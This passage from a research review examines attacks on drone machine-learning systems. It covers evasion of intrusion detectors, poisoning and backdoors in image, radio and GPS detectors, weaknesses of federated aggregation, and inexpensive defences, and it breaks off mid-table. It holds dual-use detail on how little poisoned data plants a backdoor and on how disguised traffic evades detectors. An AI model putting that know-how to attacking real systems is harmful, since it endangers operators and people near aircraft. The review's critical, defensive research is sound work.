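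*A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) distinguishes feature-space attacks, which change the row of features, from problem-space attacks, which change the packets. An outsider can delay or pad packets but usually cannot reach the row, because the detector computes it internally. The altered traffic must also still do harm. Someone who floods a drone with messages can make the traffic look normal by sending them more slowly, but the messages then no longer flood the drone.

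Limiting which columns may change, and by how much, makes altered traffic more realistic, but *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), which used such limits, cautions that they do not guarantee traffic a real attacker could send. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, likewise treats altered rows only as evidence of a weakness in the model. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), altered traffic became less effective after the researchers saved it as packet files and read it back in. A radio link, with its delays and lost packets, would probably disturb the changes more.

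### Black-box attacks on five drone detectors

Aboelmagd, Mishra and colleagues (*Impact of Query and Non-Query Black-Box Evasion Attacks*) trained five detectors to recognise false data injection, in which an attacker alters a drone's position and velocity values to lead it off course. The training data came from an earlier study by Richeson, Aboelmagd and colleagues (*Ensemble Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System for Aerial Base Stations*), which flew a DJI Tello EDU, a small educational drone. In some flights, false data physically diverted the drone from its path. Each row of the data has 31 physical features, such as position and velocity, and 34 network features, such as frame length and signal quality.

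The attackers knew neither the detectors' parameters nor their training data. They trained substitute detectors on public recordings of another Tello for the transfer attacks, and submitted rows to the detector itself for the query attacks. The table compares the results for ordinary false data with the worst results after the attackers altered it.

| Detector | Detection rate, ordinary false data | Lowest rate, transfer attacks | Lowest rate, query attacks | Accuracy, ordinary false data | Lowest accuracy after alteration |
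|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.4% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 97.2% | 54.3% |
| Support vector machine | 95.9% | 36.2% | 36.1% | 92.9% | 66.7% |
| Feedforward network | 99.4% | 76.7% | 47.5% | 99.6% | 73.4% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 54.2% | 43.2% | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| LSTM (a network for sequences) | 99.6% | 34.8% | 32.0% | 99.6% | 66.0% |

Accuracy fell less than the detection rate because accuracy also counts normal rows. The random forest missed more than 90% of altered rows but was still 54.3% accurate, since it labelled nearly everything normal. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, but this one had only five trees, each with at most two decisions in sequence, so its failure is weak evidence about random forests in general.

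The paper concludes that query attacks consistently did more damage than transfer attacks, but its figures don't support this. One of the two query methods left the feedforward network with a detection rate of 89.8%, higher than after either type of transfer attack. The other query method did clearly more damage to the feedforward and convolutional networks than the transfer attacks did. For the remaining three detectors, the strongest transfer and query attacks were within three percentage points of each other.

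Aboelmagd and colleagues consider query attacks the more realistic threat because they require no knowledge of the model. However, these attacks depend on seeing the detector's outputs, which an outsider can rarely do on somebody else's drone. In the transfer tests, the attackers' dataset had 53 features and the detectors' had 65, and the paper does not explain how changes computed for one set of features were applied to the other.

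The false-alarm rates are harder to explain, because they depend only on normal rows and altering hostile rows should not affect them. Yet the convolutional network's rate was 9.9% with ordinary false data, 39.5% in one evasion test and 0.2% in another. The paper's formulas also start from a normal row, whereas an evasion attack should disguise a hostile one. If the altered rows began as normal flight data, a detector that labelled them normal may not have missed an attack.

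The researchers edited rows in the test set but did not transmit the altered traffic. The network features include hardware addresses, which identify devices, and the paper describes no rule for keeping such fields valid. Some of the physical features are more realistic targets, because an attacker who injects false data chooses the position values directly. The researchers did not test a defence. Doh's *GIIDS-AR* reports that a black-box attack reduced another drone detector's accuracy to 72% and a white-box attack reduced its recall to 49.9%, but that adversarial training restored its performance.

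### Evasive data and merely unfamiliar data

A detector can also flag any row unlike its training data, but harmless changes, such as a new payload or a strong wind, also make a drone produce unfamiliar data. In *Generative Adversarial Evasion and Out-of-Distribution Detection for UAV Cyber-Attacks*, Panda and Guo (2025) tried to distinguish disguised rows from merely unfamiliar ones.

They used the same public Tello recordings as the attackers in the previous experiment. After processing, the data had 12,514 rows with 30 features, and they used 80% of the rows for training and 20% for testing. Their detector classified rows as normal or as one of several types of attack, with 100% accuracy on the test rows. They then trained a generator, a neural network that altered attack rows so that the detector would label them normal. They assumed that the attacker had labelled recordings of attacks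 and could query the detector.

When no feature could change by more than 3% of its range, about 80% of the altered attack rows passed as normal. With a limit of 4%, nearly all did. Random noise rarely had this effect, even when it was much larger, so the structure of the changes mattered more than their size.

To catch the disguised rows, Panda and Guo trained another neural network to estimate how probable a row is. For a row $x$ of class $c$, its score is the negative log-likelihood:

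$$\text{score}(x)=-\log p(x\mid c)$$

Less probable rows get higher scores. The researchers measured how well this score separated disguised rows from unfamiliar ones using the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the score correctly orders a random pair with one row of each kind. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The score's AUC was close to 0.99, higher than that of two established alternatives.

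The paper does not report a detection rate at a given false-alarm rate, and the AUC alone does not determine one. An AUC of 0.99 could mean that the detector catches 99% of the disguised rows with no false alarms, or that it catches none until the false-alarm rate reaches 1%. The first detector would be excellent for a drone that is rarely attacked, while the second would be nearly useless.

The comparison was also easier than the task in flight. Panda and Guo made their unfamiliar rows by adding random noise to attack rows, rather than using recordings of a new drone or unusual weather. They did not report how well the score separates disguised rows from normal ones, so the AUC does not show how many alarms an ordinary flight would cause. They also did not test an attacker who knew about the score. All of this work used recorded data, and they do not report transmitting any altered traffic.

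### High accuracy and mostly false alarms

Detectors usually reach much higher scores when nobody tries to evade them. Gharami and Moni (2025), in *An Efficient Privacy-preserving Intrusion Detection Scheme for UAV Swarm Networks*, built a lightweight detector and trained it by federated learning on four datasets, each standing in for one swarm of drones. (Their server takes a plain average of the swarms' updates, which offers no protection against a poisoned one.)

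| Dataset | Rows | Contents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAV-IDS | 98,736 | Wi-Fi traffic from three drone models | 99.99% |
| UKM-IDS | 12,887 | General network traffic with floods, port scans and web exploits | 99.46% |
| Cyber-Physical | 33,102 | Tello data with replay and denial-of-service attacks | 98.05% |
| TLM | 12,254 | Simulated flights with faults such as engine failure | 96.85% |

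The model takes up less than one megabyte and needed about two milliseconds per row on a laptop processor. That is promising for a small aircraft, though Gharami and Moni did not test it on a drone's own computer. The lowest of the four accuracies is for faults, not attacks. Gharami and Moni also ran no evasion test, and accuracy on unaltered data does not show whether a model can withstand evasion. The LSTM that Aboelmagd and colleagues tested was 99.6% accurate on ordinary data, but its detection rate fell to 32.0% on altered rows.

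High accuracy can be misleading even without evasion, because real attacks are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of rows that are hostile, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are genuine, or precision, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose one row in 10,000 is hostile, and the detector is right about 99% of hostile rows and 99% of normal rows. A million rows then contain 100 hostile ones, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 1% of the 999,900 normal rows, which is 9,999 times. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are genuine, or about 1%, although its accuracy is 99%. In a test set with equal numbers of hostile and normal rows, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. (A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate on the million rows.)

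The same calculation works for the federated detector if one assumes it is equally accurate on hostile and normal rows. At 98.05% accuracy, about 0.5% of its alarms would be genuine. At 99.99%, half would be, which is good enough for an operator to investigate each alarm but not for a drone to abandon its flight automatically. Saini and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue and reduce trust in the system.

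A detector that catches 99% of hostile rows could raise a false alarm on only about one normal row in 91,000 if nine in ten of its alarms are to be genuine. The UAV-IDS test set has fewer than 20,000 rows, so even a perfect score on it would not show that the rate is that low. A drone operator could get a better estimate by running the detector silently on many hours of ordinary flights and counting the alarms.

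### Duplicated rows, random splits and few drones

Many detectors meant for drones learn from the traffic of office or laboratory networks. The survey *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that drone links carry short messages, bursts of telemetry and radio errors, which ordinary network data does not represent well. It compares four detectors based on reinforcement learning, and none learned from recorded drone traffic: three used general network datasets and one used simulated data.

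One of the oldest general datasets, KDD Cup 1999, also contains redundant records. If copies of a row are in both the training and the test data, a model can classify the test copy from memory. Suppose 40% of the test rows have such copies and the model gets all of those right, but only 80% of the others. Its score is $0.4+0.6\times0.8=88\%$, which overstates its accuracy on new traffic by eight percentage points. A later version, NSL-KDD, addresses this, but Gharami and Moni consider both versions outdated.

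Rows do not have to be identical to cause this problem. Two rows recorded a fraction of a second apart on the same flight share weather, battery level and radio conditions. If researchers split the rows at random, most test rows will have close neighbours in the training data. Researchers can avoid this by testing on whole flights that were kept out of the training data.

*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) measured how much random splits inflate scores on DroneRF, a collection of radio recordings on which drone classifiers have exceeded 99% accuracy. With a random split, a classifier distinguishing two drone models had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, of 0.74. When tested only on recordings absent from training, it scored 0.46, no better than chance. DroneRF has only four independent recordings of each of these two drones and one recording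 without a drone. It contains radio signals rather than network traffic, so the size of the drop may differ for intrusion detectors. But Aboelmagd and colleagues, Panda and Guo, and Gharami and Moni also do not report keeping whole flights out of training.

A perfect score may also come from features that would be useless on a new flight. Panda and Guo's features include the timestamp and the frame number. If the normal flights and the attacks took place at different times, a model could separate them by time alone. Repeating the test without these two columns would show how much of the 100% score depended on them.

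The range of drones is narrow too. All three of these experiments used Tello data, in whole or in part, and UAV-IDS adds only three other models. A larger aircraft with a different autopilot and radio would produce different traffic. The researchers who recorded the Tello flights also staged the attacks, so a detector may have learned to recognise their particular tools rather than the type of attack. The review *AI-Enhanced Intrusion Detection for UAV Systems* (2025) lists the scarcity of real drone datasets and the lack of standard benchmarks among the main gaps in the field.

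### More realistic tests and inexpensive checks

Khanfor and colleagues recommend tests that vary the timing of packets, make limited changes to their contents, or replay earlier attacks with small alterations. The traffic should still follow the protocol, and the attacker should not need access to the detector's internals. Changing the packets themselves avoids impossible rows, because the detector's software then computes every column from the altered traffic. They also suggest adding small timing variations to harmless traffic to check whether a detector misclassifies an unsteady radio link as an attack. The survey proposes these tests but reports no results from them.

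Replaying altered packets still leaves out the drone's reaction. In *SLEIGHT*, Asif, Veksler and colleagues criticise offline tests for this omission. They ran closed-loop tests in simulation and with real flight controllers on a bench. Manipulated telemetry shifted drones off course while four detectors usually raised no alarm. They assumed the attacker already controlled a relay between the autopilot and the computer that guides it, and that MAVLink message signing was off. With signing on, the attacker would also need a secret key or control of a trusted device.

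Some attacks can be stopped without a learned model. Khanfor and colleagues list protocol validation and rate limits among the defences that require little computation. Protocol validation checks whether each message follows the rules of its format, so the software can reject a message if its stated length is wrong, its type does not exist or a value lies outside the permitted range. These checks take a few comparisons per message, give the same answer every time and involve no model that an attacker could mislead.

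A rate limit caps how many messages the software accepts from one sender in a given time. It needs little more than a counter for each sender. It keeps a flood of messages from overloading the processor, but it cannot free the radio channel, because the unwanted messages still take up transmission time. The limit must also allow bursts of legitimate telemetry, or it will cause data loss.

Both checks let through a false message that is correctly formatted and arrives at a normal rate. A replayed command also passes validation because it was once genuine, although signed timestamps can expose it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) lists encrypted and authenticated communications alongside intrusion detection. Authentication does not stop an attacker who has taken over a trusted device. Detecting false data from such a device requires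 cross-checks against sensors it does not control.

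## Experiments with poisoned training data

Data poisoning can take place months before a drone flies, and the attacker need not be anywhere near the aircraft.

### From data collection to fleet updates

Suppose a company trains a detector to find cracked insulators, using images from its own flights and from public collections. Anyone who contributes to a public collection can add poisoned images, whereas poisoning the company's own footage takes an insider, a stolen account or something placed in front of the camera. Staff or contractors then label the images, and someone with access to the labels can do damage by changing only those, which is called label flipping.

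Companies often start with a pretrained model, which another organisation has trained on a large general dataset, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own data. The supplier of the pretrained model may be able to plant a backdoor without seeing that data. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (2025) studies this kind of attack on models that identify radio transmitters, and assumes that the attacker cannot access the later user's data or labels.

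Later, the company retrains the model on new images and sends it to the whole fleet. Some detectors keep a store of old examples and reuse it at every update, so one corrupted entry can affect every later version of the model (*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, 2026). An attacker can also compromise the drones without poisoning any data by replacing the model file on its way to them.

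The effect of poisoning depends on what the attacker changes. Relabelling images at random makes the detector miss more cracks of every kind. Relabelling only cracked glass insulators as sound makes it miss those but still find cracks in ceramic ones. This targeted error may barely change overall accuracy. A test on glass insulators alone would reveal it, but neither that test nor overall accuracy would reveal a backdoor.

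### Poisoned images, radio signals and GPS data

Early poisoning experiments often corrupted about a fifth of the training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed that far less can be enough. They added about 50 poisoned photographs to the roughly 600,000 used to train a face-recognition model, or one in 12,000. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, even though they assumed the attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of its training data. They also showed that a physical accessory could serve as the trigger.

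Three recent experiments are more relevant to drones. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) poisoned vehicle detectors to make them label other vehicles as military trucks (*AutoDetect*). Salmi and Bogucka (2026) poisoned a network that recognises 11 types of radio modulation (*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*). Jedrzejczak, Walther and colleagues (2026) poisoned a detector of false GPS signals that ten simulated drones trained together (*Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks*).

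| Experiment | Poisoned share | Performance on clean data, before and after | Attack success | Physical trigger tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liezenga and colleagues, YOLOv10 | 20% of images | F1 score of 94.9%, then 87.9% to 92.2% | 5.2% to 10.0% | No |
| Liezenga and colleagues, YOLOv10 | 40% of images | F1 score of 94.9%, then 64.6% to 76.7% | 37.1% to 49.5% | No |
| Salmi and Bogucka | 5% of signals | Accuracy within about 2 points | About 95% | No, simulation only |
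| Jedrzejczak and colleagues | About 3% of rows, held by two drones | Accuracy of 71.1%, then 69.3% | 87.8%, against 63.7% without poisoning | No |

The vehicle detectors resisted the backdoor fairly well. With 40% of the training data poisoned, the attack worked up to half the time, but the detectors performed so poorly that any test on correctly labelled images would have exposed the problem. They also assigned clean images to the attacker's chosen class about as often as images with the trigger, and sometimes more often. The wrong labels therefore probably caused much of the drop in performance, and the result is closer to general degradation than to a backdoor.

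Other object detectors were more vulnerable. *CIS-BA* (2025) tested a backdoor in YOLOv3 on real-world video and found that attack success levelled off once more than 0.9% of the training data was poisoned, while ordinary detection stayed stable. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks* used ordinary clothing as a physical trigger, which made the boxes around people vanish in four types of detector in tests on 19 videos. Neither experiment used aerial images.

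The percentages of poisoned data are hard to compare because the datasets differ widely in size. The vehicle dataset has 1,456 images, so 0.9% of it would be 13 images, while the 50 photographs that Chen and colleagues added would make up more than 3%. An attack's success may depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset. The trigger, the attacker's goal and the detector also differed, and no experiment has varied these separately on drone images.

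The radio result looks stronger, but Salmi and Bogucka ran it entirely in simulation. "Physical" in their title refers to distortion from a simulated transmitter, which enters the training data through the received signals. They present this as a way to avoid breaking into the dataset, but their method also changes the labels of the poisoned signals, which a transmitter cannot do. The attacker would still need access to the labels or to the person who assigns them.

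They also do not report how often an unpoisoned network would give the attacker's chosen answer for the same distorted signals. This baseline matters because, in the GPS experiment, the unpoisoned detector already accepted 63.7% of the false signals that carried the trigger, so poisoning accounted for only 24 percentage points of the 87.8%.

In the GPS experiment, poisoning also made the detector worse at catching spoofed signals without the trigger. The share it caught fell from 52.9% to 36.4%, yet overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The poisoned detector accepted more signals of both kinds, so false alarms also fell, from about 17% of genuine signals to 9%, and this offset most of the loss in accuracy. An operator who looked only at accuracy would have missed that the fleet had become considerably easier to spoof.

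### Federated learning when drones see different things

In federated learning, drones send a server updates to a shared model instead of their raw data. *Federated Lightweight Intrusion Detection in Drone Swarms with Knowledge Distillation* (2026) applies the idea to intrusion detectors, using traffic recorded from DJI Tello Edu drones. The server combines the updates from $N$ drones into a new model:

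$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i(\theta_i-\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the old model, $\theta_i$ the version that drone $i$ sends back, and $\lambda_i$ the weight of that drone's update. The weights add up to one. Because the server never receives the drones' data, it cannot inspect that data for wrong labels.

The two hostile drones in the GPS experiment sent exaggerated updates, as in the earlier example of averaging. Jedrzejczak and colleagues compared several ways of combining the ten updates and measured how far the backdoor's success rose above the honest baseline with each.

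| How the server combined updates | Increase in backdoor success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average weighted by each drone's reported accuracy | 30.4 |
| Plain average | 24.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 7.9 |
| Median | 6.5 |
| Krum | 3.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.6 |
| Behavioural probing with median | −2.7 |

Weighting drones by their reported accuracy did worst. The hostile drones claimed 99% accuracy, which would have raised each one's weight from 10% to about 13% if the honest drones reported around 71%. The experiment did not include hostile drones that reported truthfully, so it does not isolate the effect of the false reports, but a server gains little by relying on accuracy figures it cannot check.

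Krum keeps only the update that lies closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates. Both require the server to assume how many drones are hostile. When the server assumed two but there were four, the increase under Multi-Krum rose from 0.6 to 28.4 points, more than under plain averaging with two hostile drones. Krum stayed stable, though it discards nine of the ten updates in every round.

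Behavioural probing tests each drone's model on trusted examples that the server has modified. The server calculates how far a model falls behind the others:

$$s_i=\frac{m-d_i}{\text{MAD}}$$

where $d_i$ is the share of modified false signals that model $i$ catches, $m$ is the median share, and MAD is the median distance of the models from $m$. The server repeats this for several kinds of modification, takes the largest value, and gives suspicious models less weight.

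Suppose the median model catches 50% of the signals and other models typically differ from it by 2 percentage points. A poisoned model that catches 30% is easy to spot because its 20-point gap is ten times the typical difference. If the drones fly in different places and their models typically differ from the median by 15 points, the same gap is only 1.3 times the typical difference. The model from an honest drone that has encountered few false signals could easily score as badly.

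The experiment confirmed this. With evenly mixed data, the method flagged the hostile drones in every round. When the share of false signals varied from 19% to 59% across drones, it flagged them only 8% of the time, and when the share varied from 12% to 72%, it never did. A stricter threshold raised the 8% detection rate to 38.9%, but the method then also flagged honest drones 11.8% of the time. The median step still limited the increase in backdoor success to 6.5 and 10.0 points in the two uneven settings, but the full method did hardly better than the median alone.

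Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023) describe the same difficulty in their survey *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*: uneven data and poisoning can both make an update look unusual. They add that radio creates another problem, because a hostile participant may overhear honest updates and imitate them. Encrypting the updates would make that harder.

Uneven data can sometimes hinder the attacker. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested backdoors in federated intrusion detectors, using general network traffic and two hostile participants out of ten. With their own defence, RepGuard, the backdoor worked 94% of the time on nearly even data but only 48% of the time on the most uneven data. With plain averaging, it worked at least 92% of the time however uneven the data was. The results varied widely between repeated runs, so the exact figures are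 unreliable. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) also reports that uneven data can make robust averaging substantially worse while making some backdoors less effective. A fleet operator therefore has to test a defence on data divided as unevenly as the fleet's own.

Tusar and Sazid also found that the strength of the trigger mattered more than the choice of defence. RepGuard cut the success rate of attacks with a weak trigger from 40% to 10%. On the same dataset, attacks with a strong trigger succeeded at least 93% of the time whatever the defence. On another dataset, the defences lowered the strong trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to between 40% and 59%.

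The researchers then let the server check for the attacker's exact trigger, and the success rate of a moderate attack fell from 49% to 12%. They argue that earlier defences often looked good because their designers had built in this knowledge. Behavioural probing had part of the same advantage. It was not given the measurement that carried the trigger, but it modified its test examples in the same way and to the same value as the attacker did. Its near-perfect result with even data may not hold against a different kind of trigger.

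Robust averaging also helped in two tests closer to aviation. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports backdoor success of 94.9% with a plain average, 49.8% with a trimmed mean or median, and 6.4% with Krum. The trimmed mean and median gave the same result because the test had only four participants, and removing the highest and lowest of four values and averaging the other two gives the median. Both of these rules failed completely when two of the four participants were hostile.

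*Hierarchical Federated Graph Attention Networks for Scalable and Resilient UAV Collision Avoidance* (2025) is unusual in measuring how an attack affects flight. Under poisoned updates and false position reports, the defended system's collision rate stayed at or below 6%, compared with more than 40% with plain averaging. Robust averaging may account for only part of the gap, because the attack combined two methods and the defended system also had a different structure.

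Removing the central server does not prevent poisoning. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), vehicles exchanged models directly, and the effects of flipped labels spread over several links to vehicles whose own data was clean. The most severe attack reduced average accuracy to 53%, close to guessing.

### Checking data before training

The company can check training data and models on the ground, without adding weight or computation to a drone. Keeping provenance records is probably the cheapest check. The company records who collected and labelled each image and when, and signs the files so that it can detect later changes. Khanfor and colleagues recommend signatures, chain-of-custody records and separate validation data to protect fleet-wide updates. An insider's poisoned images would still carry a valid signature, but the records let the company remove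 everything from a contributor it comes to suspect.

In a label audit, a person checks a random sample of images. If a share $p$ of the images has wrong labels and the reviewer recognises every wrong label, the chance of finding at least one among $n$ images is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An audit of 300 images would almost certainly expose the 20% poisoning of the vehicle detectors. If 0.9% of the images were poisoned, the audit would have a 93% chance of finding at least one. If only one in 12,000 were poisoned, as in the face-recognition experiment, the chance would be about 2.5%. Audits are therefore good at catching crude poisoning but usually miss small backdoors. They also cannot find clean-label poisoning, because the labels are correct. Radio data is harder to audit, since few people can check a recording's label by looking at it.

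Software can search the whole dataset for duplicates. Nearly identical images with different labels deserve attention because some attackers alter a copy of an existing image and relabel it. Such a search might have found the altered copies in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020), because the original images stayed in the dataset with their correct labels. It would find nothing if the attacker contributed new photographs.

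Outlier checks look for examples unlike the rest. Liezenga and colleagues trained a network to compress and reconstruct ordinary photographs, assuming it would reconstruct an artificial patch badly. On the vehicle images, the reconstruction error separated clean from poisoned images with an AUC of 0.94, and the method needed only 99 clean images from the new domain. The method was little better than guessing on the smallest patches. The smallest patch they tried had the highest attack success when 30% of the training images were poisoned, although the researchers suspected that such small patches might not poison a model effectively. They did not test whether removing the flagged images would repair a detector.

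False alarms matter less here than in flight, because the company only loses some training data. On another dataset, where half the images were poisoned, the check classified 95% of images correctly. If it were equally accurate on clean and poisoned images, and 100 of 10,000 images were poisoned, it would remove 95 of them along with 495 clean ones. Most companies could do without that many images, but the discarded ones would tend to be unusual, and a detector may need unusual images to cope with fog or snow.

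A company can also examine the trained model for signs of a backdoor. Three established methods for doing this failed to find the backdoor that Salmi and Bogucka planted. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that its improved method found 88% to 100% of backdoors from four attacks when 10% of the data was poisoned. It also reports that all methods generally find fewer backdoors when less of the data is poisoned. The attacks that harm ordinary performance least therefore also tend to be the hardest to find.

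A company can detect general degradation by testing the model on trusted data that it never uses for training. If it breaks down the results by class and condition, it can also detect many targeted errors. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that by the time the test errors look abnormal, the company has already used the computing time. Held-out data is much less effective against backdoors. Truong and colleagues found that poisoned models were almost equally accurate on clean and poisoned validation images.

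A trusted set can be small, since behavioural probing worked as well with 600 trusted rows as with 6,000. But when Jedrzejczak and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in the trusted set, the share of hostile updates that probing flagged fell from 100% to 83.3%. The trusted set therefore needs a more careful audit than the rest of the data, and fewer people should be able to change it.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

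A company that suspects a backdoor can continue training the model on data it trusts. Truong and colleagues tested this in 2020 with three image classifiers, two datasets and several digital triggers. When they poisoned about 2% of the training images in one dataset, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time for several combinations of model and trigger. They then fine-tuned each model on a clean set about a quarter the size of the poisoned one.

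Fine-tuning for a few passes through the clean data removed most of the backdoors without lowering accuracy. One network, NasNet, still gave the attacker's chosen answer for almost 20% of images with one of the triggers. Fine-tuning is a low-cost first remedy, particularly for companies that already fine-tune pretrained models, but its success depends on the network. A company also cannot confirm that the backdoor is gone, because it doesn't know the trigger.

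Newer backdoors may be harder to remove. On four image benchmarks, the attack in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) succeeded more than 97% of the time when no defence was applied, and left accuracy within two points of a clean model's. Fine-tuning worked against the backdoors of 2020, but most of those were weaker even before fine-tuning, so it may not work against newer ones. The clothing experiments also succeeded when the attacker supplied only a pretrained model, which suggests that a backdoor can survive further training by a later user. Wan and colleagues conclude that backdoors from manipulated model updates are stronger than those from poisoned data, which are relatively easy to eliminate.

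Fine-tuning on clean data also fails if the company keeps adding poisoned data. A detector retrained on a corrupted store of old examples could relearn the backdoor, so the company has to clean the store as well as the model.

### Deployed drones

Researchers poisoned all of the models in these experiments themselves, and none of the experiments documents the poisoning of a deployed drone system. Wan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there had been no widely reported backdoor attacks on wireless federated learning, though they mentioned attackers who poisoned Google's spam filter through malicious emails. A spam filter learns continually from strangers' messages, so the closest equivalent among drones would be a detector that retrains automatically on whatever its sensors record.

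The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred. If a backdoored drone misses a target, its operator will probably suspect weather, distance or an ordinary error first. Without a copy of the training data and a record of its sources, an investigator would have little chance of showing that poisoned data caused the miss.

Much of the evidence on overhead views comes from satellite images. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, a survey by Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), covers backdoors mainly as a threat to Earth observation, and *OOBA* (2026) reports a backdoor that shifts bounding boxes and changes labels in two public remote-sensing datasets. Detectors on drones can probably learn backdoors too, since they use similar networks and also have to find small objects from above.

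The success rates are much less likely to carry over. Xu and colleagues report that viewing angle and changes over time are the main obstacles to physical adversarial examples in remote sensing, and both would affect a physical trigger seen from a moving drone. A trigger might work better than an adversarial patch under these conditions, because the model has learned to respond to it, but only if the poisoned training images included similar views. Nobody seems to have tested this in flight.

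## Measurements of low-cost defences

A company can check its training data on the ground, where time and computing power are fairly easy to find, but defences against evasion often have to run in flight on a small computer that is already running other tasks.

### What a defence costs

A defence may add delay or require more training time, memory, battery power, sensors or staff time. Adversarial training can make training seven times as long, but it doesn't slow the finished network. A filter that cleans each camera frame may need no training, but it delays every frame during flight.

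A single cost rating does not show whether a defence needs computation on the ground or on the aircraft. A January 2026 survey by Sharifi and colleagues rates the cost of input filtering as low, comparisons between frames or sensors as medium, and adversarial training as high. It describes the computation needed for adversarial training as prohibitive for small drones. But that computation happens on the ground, so the rating hardly matters to an operator whose only limit is the aircraft's processor, though it does matter to one who is short of computing time.

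Staff time is easy to overlook when comparing defences. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues propose scoring them on real-time capability, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and resource use, but not separately on labour. If a person needs two minutes to draw boxes around the cars in one aerial image, labelling 780 images takes 26 hours. A defence that needs ten times as many images would require 260 hours of labelling, even if it needs little computation.

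### Aerial detectors with few training images

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, compared several defences on 843 images of the side street that Du and colleagues had filmed. They used 780 images for training and 63 for testing, and started with a YOLOv3 detector trained on general overhead images of cars. The attacker could put one patch on a car's roof.

They also tried adversarial training but left out the results because it was unstable on this small dataset and performed badly in every setting. They cite an earlier adversarially trained detector that lost 36% of its mean average precision on clean images. There is therefore little measured evidence that standard adversarial training works for aerial detectors with only a few hundred training images.

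Their own method, ARMOR, trains the detector without searching for worst-case perturbations. It first fine-tunes the detector on the site's images, with simulated weather added. It then blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and places patches of random pixels on the cars, so that the detector learns to rely on the car rather than its surroundings and to detect it even when its roof is covered. Training on these images alone made the detector report many cars that weren't there, so the last phase mixes the full images back in. The method needs no labels beyond those for ordinary fine-tuning and adds no delay in flight.

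The table shows the average confidence score for real cars. The usual minimum for reporting a car is 0.50. The attacker computed the patch against the original detector, without knowing about any defence.

| Defence | No patch | Transferred patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuning with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| JPEG compression (SHIELD) | 0.96 | 0.42 |
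| Patch detection and masking (PAD) | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 |

A patch computed against the retrained detector itself lowered the score to 0.62 for ARMOR and to between 0.14 and 0.30 for the others. Wang and colleagues then varied the attack on ARMOR in five ways and got scores from 0.48 to 0.66. The strongest version brought the average car's score just below the usual minimum.

Average precision for ordinary fine-tuning without simulated weather was 0.39 with the transferred patch and 0.27 with the defence-aware one. Adding simulated weather raised these figures to 0.99 and 0.95, close to ARMOR's 1.00 and 0.97. The patch had lowered the cars' scores, but nearly every car still scored higher than the false boxes. A lower score threshold might therefore have recovered most of the missed cars without extra computation. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and a threshold that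 suits 63 images of one street could cause many false alarms elsewhere. Simulated rain, fog and snow, which are among the cheapest defences, still produced most of the gain in average precision.

ARMOR also gave higher confidence scores than fine-tuning alone in other settings. On 541 drone images of a car park with a defence-aware patch, ARMOR's average score was 0.71, against 0.43 for fine-tuning alone. With printed patches on car roofs in the side street, the scores were 0.75 and 0.38. The printed test had no random pattern for comparison, but a random patch applied in software lowered ARMOR's score only to 0.87.

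ARMOR did less well on fast-moving cars, which Wang and colleagues simulated with three palm-sized model cars. Motion blur lowered its score to 0.65 even without a patch, while the fine-tuned detector scored 0.95. They suspect that blur affects ARMOR because it relies so heavily on a car's appearance. A drone's own vibration also blurs images, so an operator would need to add blurred examples to the training set or at least test for the problem.

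### Adversarial training for radio classifiers

Gazit and colleagues call for adversarial training of radio drone detectors but did not test it, so the available measurements come from modulation classifiers. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier of 24 modulation types on examples from a ten-step PGD attack. They compared this adversarial training with their denoising network, which cleans each signal before it reaches an ordinary classifier. On one desktop graphics card, adversarial training took 14.68 hours and the denoising network took 1.21 hours.

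The table includes values calculated from several results that were reported as relative improvements. The DeepFool and C&W attacks search for the smallest input change that alters the model's output, whereas PGD keeps the change to each input value within a fixed limit.

| Test | Accuracy with adversarial training | Accuracy with the denoising network |
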